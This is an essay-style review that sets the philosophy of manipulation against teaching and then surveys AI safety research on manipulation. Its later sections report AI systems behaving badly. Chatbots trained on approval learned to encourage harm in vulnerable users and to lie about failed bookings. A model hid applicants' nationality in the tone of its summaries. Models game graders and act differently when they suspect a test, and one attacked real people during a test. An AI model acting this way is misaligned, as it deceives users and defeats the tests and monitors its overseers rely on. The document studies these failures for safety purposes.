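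Others doubt that manipulation has to involve disrespect for a person's autonomy, meaning their ability to run their own life. Sarah Buss argues that manipulators usually rely on their targets to make their own choices, and that people falling in love often manipulate each other without doing anything wrong. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that none of the features that can make manipulation wrong is present in every case, and that disrespect for autonomy is one that can be missing.

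### Manipulating with good reasons

Hanna and Renzo both expect manipulation to make the target reason or choose badly in some way. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argued that it doesn't have to. In one of Gorin's examples, someone plans to tell an outrageous lie in two months and spends that time winning the victim's trust with sensible advice, sound arguments and easily checked true statements. The liar then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. A victim who later read about the plan in the liar's journal could reasonably feel manipulated, even though the advice was good and the victim was right to follow it.

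Another example is a candidate for president who cares only about global warming but can't win on that issue. She finds out which other policies voters like and argues for them persuasively. Once elected, she aggressively pursues environmental policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin says we can suppose the popular policies were also the right ones, so people had good reasons to vote for her.

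Gorin explains these cases with an idea from Claudia Mills, who wrote in 1995 that manipulators treat reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". Mills observed that a bad reason can move people as well as a good one. Gorin adds that a manipulator who cares only about what works will use good reasons whenever they work better. Klenk's account of manipulators as indifferent to reasons is based on much the same idea.

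Renzo could reply that the liar was only preparing to manipulate someone, just as someone who buys a crowbar may only be preparing for a burglary. The candidate also hid what she most wanted to do in office, and that may be the problem rather than her arguments. Without the hidden plans, both cases look like the selfish teacher from the previous section, who explains the figures well and manipulates nobody. Gorin's examples show that sound arguments can be part of a manipulative plan, but they are less convincing as evidence that a sound argument can be manipulative without such a plan.

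They do show how hard it can be to detect manipulation by examining what someone says. An inspector who checked every piece of advice the liar gave in those two months would have found nothing wrong.

### Explaining the influence to the listener

If a hidden plan makes these cases manipulative, one way to test for manipulation is to imagine revealing the plan. In *Manipulation in Politics and Public Policy*, Dowding and Oprea (2024) propose a "hypothetical disclosure test", in which the influencer imagines giving the listener a full and truthful explanation of what they are doing and why. The more embarrassing this would be, the more manipulative the influence. It also matters whether the listener would feel manipulated on hearing the explanation. A cafeteria could put up a sign without embarrassment saying that it keeps healthy food at eye level because people tend to choose what they see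 there. A supermarket might be less willing to announce that it rents its eye-level shelves to the highest bidder.

The honest adviser could tell the client, "You seem to be giving last year's loss too much weight, so I'm showing you the figures for thirty years." The dishonest adviser would have to say, "You seem to be giving last year's loss too much weight, so I'm reminding you of a crash. Frightened clients buy this product, and I get a commission." Both explanations begin with what the adviser knows about the client, and the client would probably object only to how the dishonest adviser uses that knowledge.

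Gorin's liar also fails the test, because the liar would have to admit to giving good advice so that the victim would believe a lie later. The test gives an awkward result for Hackenburg and colleagues' method of sending the most persuasive draft reply, because many users would dislike learning that a chatbot had chosen its words this way, even if the reply was true.

People sometimes ask instead whether the influence would still work once the listener understood it, but this test errs in both directions. Alan Strudler, for instance, thought it was enough for manipulation that a chain of events changes someone's behaviour only because they are unaware of it. A teenager's nagging passes the test, because it works just as well after the teenager has announced it. The test also wrongly excludes some good teaching, which would not work if the teacher explained it first. A physics teacher might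 ask a class to guess whether a heavy ball or a light one will land first, expecting most pupils to guess wrong and remember the answer better because it surprised them. Announcing this beforehand would ruin the lesson, but few pupils would mind hearing about it afterwards.

So it is better to ask whether the listener would object to the explanation, which can come later. The test is still unreliable if the influence has changed how the listener judges such things. A client who has learned to trust an adviser completely might hear about the commission and approve of that too.

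### When honest argument is disrespectful

Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that people can offer each other honest arguments and still fail to respect each other's reason. Giving someone reasons can be paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with them for their own good, if it comes from distrust of their ability to think for themselves, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on something that is theirs to decide.

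Suppose a client understands the long-run figures but keeps some savings in cash anyway, because it helps them sleep. The client asks the adviser to drop the subject, but the adviser still sends a new chart every week in case the client hasn't understood. Even though every chart is accurate and the adviser gains nothing from sending them, the client could reasonably feel insulted.

Philosophers who respond to Tsai disagree about what is wrong in such cases. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) accepts that giving reasons can be wrong, but argues that the wrong lies in going against the person's will. On that view, the important fact would be that the client asked the adviser to stop. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is paternalistic about beliefs, because it interferes with someone's inquiry to improve what they believe. Keeping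 quiet can also be disrespectful. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, takes as a premise that trying to persuade people is an essential way of recognising that they can reason. An adviser who assumes the client wouldn't follow the figures, and so never mentions them, shows just as much distrust as one who sends a chart every week.

Marshall's *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* builds on Tsai's work by posing a dilemma about political argument. People often keep their political beliefs partly for personal reasons, such as staying close to family and friends, but they also tend to see those beliefs as evidence of their own good judgement. Someone trying to change such a belief can ignore the personal reasons, which is insensitive; mention them openly, which is rude because it suggests that the other person did not reach the belief by thinking well; or address them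 covertly, which is manipulative.

Marshall thinks political persuasion can be justified even when it is disrespectful. If it does enough good, that may outweigh the disrespect, though the persuader may still owe an apology. Fully informed consent can remove the disrespect altogether. People who sign up for a course have partly given that consent, which may be why a teacher can correct them repeatedly without insulting them.

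These cases make it hard to separate teaching from manipulation by respect alone. The weekly charts are disrespectful, but they leave the client with true beliefs and a way to check them, so they still count as teaching. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes someone who keeps offering unwelcome rational arguments about someone else's decision, and concludes that this is too much influence but not manipulation. An account based on respect therefore has to specify a particular kind of disrespect, as Renzo does.

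### Teaching and indoctrination

Philosophers of education approached the line between teaching and manipulation by asking what makes something teaching. In *The Language of Education* (1960), Israel Scheffler argued that teachers must, at least at some points, submit to the pupil's understanding and independent judgement. A teacher has to let pupils ask for reasons and accept that they may find the answers inadequate. An adviser who gives a client the long-run figures to check at home takes this risk, unlike one who says only "trust me, stay invested".

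Scheffler's condition resembles the disclosure test, except that the pupil can actually ask the questions. But the condition must require more than answers from the teacher. The dishonest adviser might welcome questions about the crash, because the true answers are frightening, but can't accept a client who thinks it over calmly and decides not to buy.

Vance Kasten compared teaching with manipulation in a 1980 article. For Kasten, manipulation occurs when someone misleads people so that what they do differs in kind from what they intend to do. The client intends to protect their savings but buys an expensive product. A pupil might likewise intend to learn history but learn a political party's slogans instead.

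That pupil's lessons would be a case of *indoctrination*, which philosophers of education debated at length in the 1960s and 1970s. They looked for the difference between indoctrination and teaching in four places:

| What might make it indoctrination | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Drilling pupils and discouraging questions | Children learn multiplication tables by drill |
| Content | Teaching doctrines that nobody knows to be true | A teacher can forbid questions about true science |
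| Intention | Wanting pupils to believe something whatever the evidence | A sincere teacher can close pupils' minds without meaning to |
| Outcome | Pupils hold beliefs that no evidence can change | Some pupils become dogmatic despite good teaching |

In defining indoctrination, Antony Flew emphasised content and Ivan Snook emphasised intention. Harvey Siegel later emphasised how the pupil ends up holding the belief. Apart from content, these criteria match the means, aims and effects in accounts of manipulation. None of the three writers emphasised how well the teacher understands the pupil. It would be odd to add that as a criterion, because understanding pupils is part of teaching them well.

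Young children are a hard case for all these views. A two-year-old can't weigh the reasons for staying out of the road, so a parent has to get the child to stay out by some other means. Scheffler's condition can't apply yet, because the child has little independent judgement for the parent to submit to. If manipulation is any influence that doesn't engage a person's reason, most early upbringing would be manipulation.

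R. S. Peters argued in the 1960s that passing on some beliefs without giving reasons is unavoidable, and that children have to acquire habits before they can reason about them. Siegel answered that this isn't indoctrination if it helps the child learn to ask for reasons and judge them later. A parent might say that cars hurt people, or that a monster under the road eats children. Either might keep the child safe, but the child can later find out why the first is true and will have to unlearn the second.

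An adult's approval of how their parents influenced them as a child counts for little unless the adult can also question that upbringing, because a thoroughly indoctrinated adult may approve too.

A parent also understands a small child's mind far better than the child understands the parent's. Few of the other relationships discussed here are so unequal in knowledge, yet hardly anyone thinks this inequality makes raising children manipulative.

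### When knowledge makes the difference

Step 2 of the argument would fail if some account made manipulation depend on what the influencer knows, and two seem to. The first is Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition, under which a manipulator tries to influence someone by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness.

The word "supposed" means that this kind of manipulation requires a belief that the listener has a weakness, but the belief can be false. An adviser who flatters a client they mistakenly believe to be vain is still attempting manipulation. But the honest adviser also believes that the client has a weakness, and uses that belief to help the client stop giving recent losses too much weight. Holding such a belief therefore can't be what makes someone a manipulator. Deception, the other half of Rudinow's definition, doesn't require a belief about any particular person's weakness,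 since someone can send a million identical fraudulent emails without one.

The second account comes from Mills, who thinks a manipulator knowingly disguises bad reasons as good ones. The adviser must therefore know that a past crash is a poor reason to pay 2% a year. This is knowledge about investments, which the adviser could have without meeting the client. It isn't sufficient for manipulation either, since the honest adviser also has it and might explain to the client why the crash is a poor reason.

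Gorin suggests adding to Mills's account that manipulators can also exploit mistakes their listeners already make. In his example, a man who will inherit from his cousin gives the cousin strong arguments against the existence of God, knowing that the cousin believes life without God is not worth living. The man relies on the cousin's existing mistake about what would follow if God did not exist, without disguising any bad reason as a good one.

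With that addition, knowledge of a listener can decide the matter. Suppose two advisers describe a fund's past performance in the same words, earn the same commission and don't mention the yearly fee. Both clients believe the fund is free. One adviser knows this and keeps quiet to make the sale. The other wouldn't mind profiting from such a mistake, but assumes the client has read about the fee in the brochure. Only the first adviser exploits the client's mistake, and the only relevant difference between the two advisers is what they know about their clients. The table adds two advisers who want their clients to understand.

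| | Knows the client thinks the fund is free | Doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to profit from the mistake | Keeps quiet and exploits the mistake | Says nothing about the fee, but doesn't exploit the mistake |
| Wants the client to understand | Tells the client about the fee | May leave the client mistaken by accident |

The two advisers on the left know the same thing about the client, but only one manipulates, which is all that step 3 requires. The two advisers in the top row differ in what they know, and again only one manipulates, at least on the account Gorin takes from Mills. (Klenk might count both as manipulators, because neither cares whether the client sees the reasons.) Knowledge of the listener is therefore necessary for some kinds of manipulation but not sufficient for any.

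Shlomo Cohen doubts that manipulation can be defined, and he gives such knowledge a less definite role. He lists features that make an influence more like manipulation, including "getting into the target's head" and exploiting psychological vulnerabilities. A sales pitch might seem more manipulative, then, if it depends on intimate knowledge of the client. But Cohen doesn't treat any feature as necessary or sufficient, and a good tutor also gets into a pupil's head.

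Knowledge can even count in an influencer's favour. Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, gives two reasons why manipulation is wrong: it insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy, and it replaces the choices of the people whose lives are at stake. If the second is bad because outsiders usually know less about a person's life than the person does, it is a weaker objection to an influencer who knows the person very well, but the first still applies however much the influencer knows.

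Some philosophers think it is wrong to hold unchecked power over people even without using it, and they could object to the knowledge itself. But their objection would be to the power, and it would apply to a good teacher as much as to a manipulator.

Step 4 therefore has to be narrowed, as Tarsney's account already required, to the claim that no amount of knowledge about a listener is enough by itself to make influence manipulative.

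## Resting safety on what an AI is trained to pursue

Step 5 of the argument says that safety must rest on an AI's objectives, and not on withholding. Step 4, once narrowed, says only that no amount of knowledge about a listener is enough by itself to make influence manipulative. Getting from one to the other takes two more premises:

- A safeguard has to act on whatever separates manipulation from teaching.
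- Of the things developers can act on, only objectives separate the two.

The first premise doesn't hold for every safeguard. Cutting off the oxygen puts out a fire, even though safe and dangerous fires both need oxygen. The second premise conflicts with accounts that distinguish teaching from manipulation by the means used, because a rule requiring an adviser to state the total cost regulates those means directly.

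So step 5 doesn't follow. A weaker claim, that developers gain more safety by working on objectives than on anything else, could still be true. That depends on whether they can build a system that understands people but gains nothing from misleading them, and whether they can tell that they have succeeded.

### What training on users' approval can produce

Users rate chatbots for free with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which gives developers a reason to train on those ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and mostly behaved well. They repeatedly let it talk to the simulated users, then trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. It learned harmful behaviour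 within a few rounds.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a harmful wish | Encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking a ticket | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Say that it had worked, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user trying it and enjoying it | Leave out the bad consequences |
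| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | Agree strongly with even extreme views |

Most real people would probably not thank a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so in a further experiment only some of the therapy users rewarded this. Another model wrote background stories for these users that implied they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users' stories implied that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gullible or dependent, the chatbot learned to encourage harm when talking to them and to give everyone else proper advice. The result didn't depend on telling the chatbot that these users were gullible.

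A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that of 100 users, 2 approve only of encouragement and 98 approve only of good advice. A chatbot that gives everyone good advice gets 98 good ratings, and one that encourages everyone gets 2. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can give each what it approves of and get all 100. Training that keeps rewarding more approval will therefore push the chatbot to identify the 2 users who want encouragement and encourage them.

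Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added little to persuasion on average, but an average could easily miss an effect on two people in a hundred. One point in favour of withholding personal information from a chatbot is that, as Williams and colleagues note, it usually has none about the paid staff who rate its answers and so can't target them individually.

They also tried two safeguards. Mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training did little, even when these made up 75% of the data. Having another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to put people off, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

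Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed the problem. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot's scores were no different from the original model's. Adding the safety examples improved the scores but did not make the therapy conversations much safer.

The researchers picked settings where they expected trouble, and no real users took part, so the results don't measure how common manipulation is. They do show that an objective can produce it even if the developers only wanted satisfied users. That is a reason to pay attention to objectives, but it also suggests that a developer who relies on them for safety has to get them very nearly right.

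### Removing the reward for changing people

An adviser can benefit from noticing that a client is afraid without benefiting from making the client afraid. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) applies this distinction to AI systems, showing how to use a causal diagram to identify what a system could have an incentive to observe and what it could have an incentive to control. A developer who wants a system to understand people without manipulating them would ideally keep the first incentive and remove the second.

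Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to do this. Suppose a sales chatbot's reward is a sale. Its message can lead to a sale in two ways:

$$\text{message}\ \to\ \text{what is on offer}\ \to\ \text{sale}$$

$$\text{message}\ \to\ \text{client's fear}\ \to\ \text{sale}$$

They call something like the client's fear a *delicate* state, because it is hard to say what it should be and easy for someone to manipulate it. Their method removes the credit that a message earns along the second path. Write $S_a$ for what is on offer after message $a$, $Z_a$ for the client's fear after that message, and $R$ for the reward. In a single step, ordinary training favours the message that maximises

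$$\mathbb{E}\,[R(S_a,Z_a)],\qquad\text{and theirs favours the one that maximises}\qquad \mathbb{E}\,[R(S_a,Z_{\bar a})].$$

Here $\bar a$ is a default message, such as a neutral greeting. The system gets credit for what it offers, but the calculation sets the client's fear to what it would have been after the greeting.

The invented figures below give the chance of a sale.

| | Client is calm | Client is afraid |
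|---|---|---|
| Explain the figures and offer the cheap fund | 40% | 20% |
| Talk about a crash and offer the 2% product | 10% | 60% |

Suppose the client arrives calm, and talk of a crash would frighten them. Ordinary training scores the explanation at 40% and talk of a crash at 60%, so it favours talk of a crash. The path-specific objective scores talk of a crash as if the client were still calm, which lowers it to 10%, so it favours the explanation.

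But if the client arrives afraid and the greeting doesn't change that, the comparison is between 20% and 60%. The system then does best by selling the expensive product, even though it has no reason to frighten anyone itself.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt describe a similar result in a toy example. An agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and scores 10, while the path-specific agent goes the long way round and scores 1. If the person ends up in the river by accident, however, the path-specific agent takes the short path. The researchers think designers often want this behaviour, since an agent should respond to changes in the world. But it leaves a serious gap for manipulation, because many manipulators exploit mistakes they did nothing to cause. For example, the therapy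 users in the previous experiment already wanted to do something harmful, and the chatbot only had to agree.

The method is also awkward for teaching, because a tutor has to change what pupils believe. If a developer treated all of a pupil's beliefs as delicate, the tutor would get no credit for teaching anything. The developer would have to decide, for example, that beliefs about fractions are fair to change but the pupil's attachment to the app is not. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical choice.

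Removing a system's incentive to change people also doesn't stop it from changing them by accident. In a simulation of article recommendations, users became more interested in whatever they saw. The path-specific objective slowed this drift in their preferences without making the recommendations noticeably less accurate, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is therefore safe only if people are *stable*, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do them much harm.

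### Penalising changes in what people want

A developer could instead predict how a system will change people and penalise it for the changes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, used records of past choices to train a model of how users' preferences develop. The model could then estimate a new recommender's effect on those preferences before deployment.

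It is hard to say which changes in preference are bad, so they chose two comparisons that seemed fairly safe. One was the user's preferences at the start. The other was the preferences the user would have developed by seeing random items, as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. At each step, the training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\hat r(u^{\text{now}})+\nu_1\,\hat r(u^{\text{start}})+\nu_2\,\hat r(u^{\text{random}})\,\big],$$

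where $\hat r(u)$ is how much the chosen item would appeal to someone with preferences $u$, and the weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the two comparisons matter. Suppose a recommender turns a cautious saver into a keen day trader. Day-trading videos would score well on the first term but badly on the second, because the person who first opened the app would not have wanted them.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained two recommenders on their learned model, then tested them on the simulated users the model was meant to imitate. The table gives the recommenders' total scores.

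| Appeal of the chosen items, judged by | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| the user's current preferences | 6.40 | 5.48 |
| the user's starting preferences | −1.24 | 5.61 |
| preferences after random items | −1.83 | 4.43 |

The penalty reduced the appeal to current preferences by about a seventh, but users ended up choosing things that their earlier selves would also have liked. Training directly on the simulated users, without the learned model, gave only slightly better results overall.

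Real people are more complicated than the simulated ones. The researchers had to assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices, and they set up the simulation so that a recommender would gain by shifting people's tastes. They also acknowledge that their method will penalise some harmless changes. If a client came to prefer cheap funds after learning how fees add up, the method would penalise the teacher for that change.

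This safeguard needs a good model of how people change, so a developer who withheld all such knowledge could not use it. The developer could perhaps use the model only in training and leave it out of the finished product. But anyone with the model could also remove the penalty and search for the recommender that changes people most.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Some manipulation takes several conversations. Gorin's liar, for example, plans to give good advice for two months before telling the lie. *Reinforcement learning*, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, can encourage such plans because it usually gives early actions credit for later rewards. A chatbot could learn to make a client anxious in one conversation because this leads to a sale in the next.

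Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that credit. If $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, ordinary training and their method favour actions that maximise, respectively,

$$r_i+r_{i+1}+\dots+r_T\qquad\text{and}\qquad r^{I}_i+r^{A}_i.$$

The first expression adds up all rewards to the end. In the second, $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what happens. The system can still learn long plans, but only from steps that look sensible to the overseer in advance. An overseer who reviewed the first meeting would presumably disapprove of frightening the client, and the later sale would add nothing to the reward for that meeting.

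One of their experiments involved something close to paltering. A version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash summarised a loan application without giving the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only that summary. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Another model penalised any mention of nationality.

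With ordinary training, the system learned to convey an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The system presented these figures as a strength when the application described her as Welsh, but warned that she had very little left over when the application described her as English. The new method used the same supervision but gave the summary no credit for the later decision, and the system didn't learn to convey nationality this way.

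The method doesn't help when a single reply is enough to earn the reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the therapy and political conversations consisted of one reply each, so the method would not have prevented the harm. It might have helped where good ratings came only after the user had acted on the advice.

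It also leaves the system with an incentive to manipulate the overseer by making a plan look more useful than it is. The overseer can't make up for this by checking the results. In a version of the loan experiment, approval depended on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the summary, and the summaries became slanted again. A tutor trained this way could therefore get no credit for its pupils' later exam results, which are some of the best evidence of whether it taught them anything. It would also tend not to discover good methods that the overseer didn't recognise. In 2025 the training method's designers advised against using it on the systems of the time, because they thought its drawbacks would be worth accepting only for much more capable ones.

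### A predictor that wants nothing from people

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues would avoid giving the system any goals in the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain what it observes and answer questions, but not act. One part would form theories that might account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Such a system could estimate how frightened a client was and predict what the client would do after hearing about a crash, without having any goal for what the client bought.

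This would separate knowing about people from trying to influence them more completely than the other proposals do. But other people would still ask the questions. If a salesperson asked which of ten messages was most likely to make a client buy, an accurate answer would identify the best pitch of the ten. Hackenburg and colleagues used a predictor in much this way to choose the most persuasive draft reply to send.

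The same knowledge could protect people. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using their system as a guardrail for other AIs. In that role, a system that can predict well what a client will believe could flag a reply that would leave the client with a false belief.

Predictions can also influence what they predict. Suppose a nervous client sells in 90% of cases after reading "there is a 90% chance you will sell", and in 50% of cases after reading "there is a 50% chance". Both predictions are honest and turn out to be right. But the average squared error is $0.9\times0.1=0.09$ for the first and $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ for the second, so training that rewarded accuracy on predictions the client had read would favour the first, which makes the client more likely to sell. Developers can avoid rewarding this by scoring the system only on past events or on predictions that nobody involved has seen.

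### Finding out what a system pursues

These designs all change what training rewards. Developers can check the reward directly, because they wrote it, but they can't tell from it what the system has learned to pursue. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say that their method only removes an incentive, and that a model with a settled "character" might still carry out plans that its training never encouraged.

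Training can also teach a model to pursue the wrong part of a good reward. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research reports that its work with OpenAI showed that models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what users ask for as reinforcement learning goes on. Suppose a developer rewards a financial chatbot when a grader judges that clients have understood their choices. The chatbot might learn to help clients understand or to satisfy the grader, and nobody could tell which from its behaviour until the grader made a mistake.

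The natural response is to test the chatbot in situations where the two aims would lead it to behave differently, but that becomes harder if the model suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audits looked inside Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that suspicion of a test had affected a choice, and found them in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American ones within months.

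A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters if it changes how the model behaves. In a quick and tentative experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut 57% of the time without it and 53% with it.

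A change of that size would greatly weaken the evidence from a test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a financial chatbot is secretly pursuing sales, that such a chatbot would frighten 34% of clients in ordinary use, and that an honest one would frighten none. If a chatbot pursuing sales behaved the same way in tests, it would get through ten separate test conversations without frightening anyone only $0.66^{10}\approx1.6\%$ of the time, so passing all ten would lower the chance that the chatbot is pursuing sales from 10% to about 0.2%. But if it recognised tests and frightened only 7% of clients in them, it would pass all ten $0.93^{10}\approx48\%$ of the time, and passing would lower the chance only to about 5%.

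Models don't always behave better in tests, though. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its performance a lot if the description was right and worsened it a lot if the description was wrong. This may explain the result with Fable 5.2, because the added sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured. Since models can also do worse in tests, developers can't simply assume that tests make a system look safer than it is and adjust for that.

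Asking a model for its reasons, or reading the reasoning it writes before acting, doesn't settle what it is pursuing. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often argued, on weak grounds, that its targets were not real. Yet it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Williams and colleagues saw something similar in their therapy chatbot, whose written reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as for the user's own good.

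Developers are trying to check in other ways. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, and says that each has limits. Transluce, an outside group, will spend six weeks at OpenAI studying how well the company's tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Monitoring real conversations avoids the artificial setting of a test. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor seem to be weakening, based on its tests of models before release. Monitoring may also work less well for manipulation than for an attack on a computer, because a speaker's words often don't show their aim.

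Even a developer who had verified a system's objective would have to consider who gives it instructions. If the objective is to help the company that runs the system, that company can give it a bad aim, as the experiments with instructed persuasion showed. Training can make a model refuse, as GPT-5.2 often did when researchers told it to promote conspiracy theories. But a careful salesperson could avoid revealing the aim by asking one chatbot for an accurate history of market crashes, asking another which clients have sounded worried lately, and then sending the history to those clients with an offer of the 2% product.

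## Keeping models of people out of an AI

A safeguard can restrict something other than what makes an action wrong. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whether a toxic chemical counts as a weapon depends on what its owner means to do with it. Chlorine, for example, counts as a weapon if its owner plans to put it in artillery shells, but not if they plan to disinfect water with it. Because intentions are hard to inspect, the treaty also regulates particular chemicals whatever their intended use. A country may hold at most one tonne of the most dangerous ones, such as sarin, even for research. It must also declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of phosgene, which was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

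Something similar could work for AI. An AI that can't predict how people will respond can't manipulate them skilfully, whatever its objective. This is the best reply to step 5, and it looks stronger the harder it is for developers to find out what a system pursues. It doesn't cover crude manipulation, because even in the fund fees example, a plain lie didn't require knowing how the client guessed. Knowledge of people is also more like phosgene than sarin, because teachers and doctors need it every day.

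### The case for ignorance

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant imagine a highly capable AI that designs a public transport system for a new city. Its developers think it is safe but aren't certain, so they first run it on data about imaginary cities. The designs look sensible and come with good arguments. The developers then have to decide whether to trust it with the real city.

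For Kumar and Garrabrant, how reliably people can judge an AI's work depends on whether the AI has a model of them. If it knows only about transport, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also knows what convinces engineers, it may have found a design that convinces them but has few other merits. The engineers' review is then a less independent check. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, which measures a student's knowledge less well if the student prepared by studying past papers.

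Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose half of such AIs are sound and produce good designs, 90% of which engineers approve. The other half are faulty and produce bad designs. If a faulty AI knows nothing about engineers, they approve 10% of its designs, so an approved design has a $0.45/(0.45+0.05)=90\%$ chance of being good. If a faulty AI knows how to convince engineers and gets 80% of its designs approved, that chance falls to $0.45/(0.45+0.40)\approx53\%$, even though the engineers are just as careful.

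Keeping models of people out of an AI doesn't remove the problem completely. Developers who keep adjusting the AI until its designs pass their checks may end up with one that happens to fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker, because it acts only when someone changes the AI, not every time the AI searches for a design.

They also worry about ordinary programming mistakes, such as a reversed sign that makes a system pursue the opposite of its goal. This happened at OpenAI later the same year, while researchers were training a language model on people's ratings of its text. A bug reversed the reward, so the model learned to write whatever people would rate lowest. The researchers had told the raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the training had finished. A reversed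 sign would just make a Go program lose, but this bug did something worse because the model had learned what people object to.

Kumar and Garrabrant also raise risks that are more speculative. If an AI cares about what people value, someone could control it by threatening those things. A very detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer. They don't regard their arguments as decisive.

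In a 2021 debate with Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, Garrabrant gave a reason for the idea that now seemed stronger than those in the original essay. Researchers who look inside an AI may one day be able to tell whether it is thinking about physics or about people. Telling whether it means to help people or manipulate them is much harder, because the two kinds of thinking have so much in common. Step 1 therefore becomes an argument for withholding models of people, since if teaching and manipulation look alike inside an AI, it may be easier to check that the AI isn't modelling people at all. Shah agreed that this kind of checking gets harder as a task gets closer to manipulation, but was more hopeful that people could do it.

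Another argument for withholding models of people applies even if the AI's objective is good. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that people are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere with their choices at will, even if that person never uses it. The usual example is a slave with a kind master. Pettit counted manipulation as interference, so a company that could have its chatbot manipulate users at will would have this power over them, even if the chatbot always behaved honestly.

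That would be a wrong in the capability itself, though not manipulation, and the remedy doesn't have to be keeping the AI ignorant of people. Pettit is concerned with power that the people under it can't control, and users might gain some control if they could see the company's instructions to the chatbot, take their data elsewhere, or complain to a regulator that can act. The argument for withholding models of people from the AI is strongest where users have none of these protections.

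### Training without people, filtering and unlearning

The most thorough way to keep an AI from learning about people is to give it no information about them. For example, a program can learn Go by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to model people than one trained on human text and video. They admit that some information about people would still get in. Even abstract puzzles reveal a little about whoever designed them, and the specification for a good transport system has to mention passengers.

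Language models learn from text that people wrote, much of it about other people, so a developer who wanted to keep models of people out of an AI would have to remove that knowledge. Most of what researchers know about doing this comes from other subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to train models without knowledge related to biological weapons. They made a list of technical terms and flagged any document that contained at least two of them. In one version they removed all the flagged documents, which made up about 8% of the main training data. In another, for the last stage of training, a second program read the flagged documents and put back the harmless ones.

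O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on what was left. When these models had to judge possible answers without seeing them side by side, they did no better than chance on questions about the missing subject. Their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. The models also resisted relearning the missing material when trained on about 300 million *tokens* (words or parts of words) of it over 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

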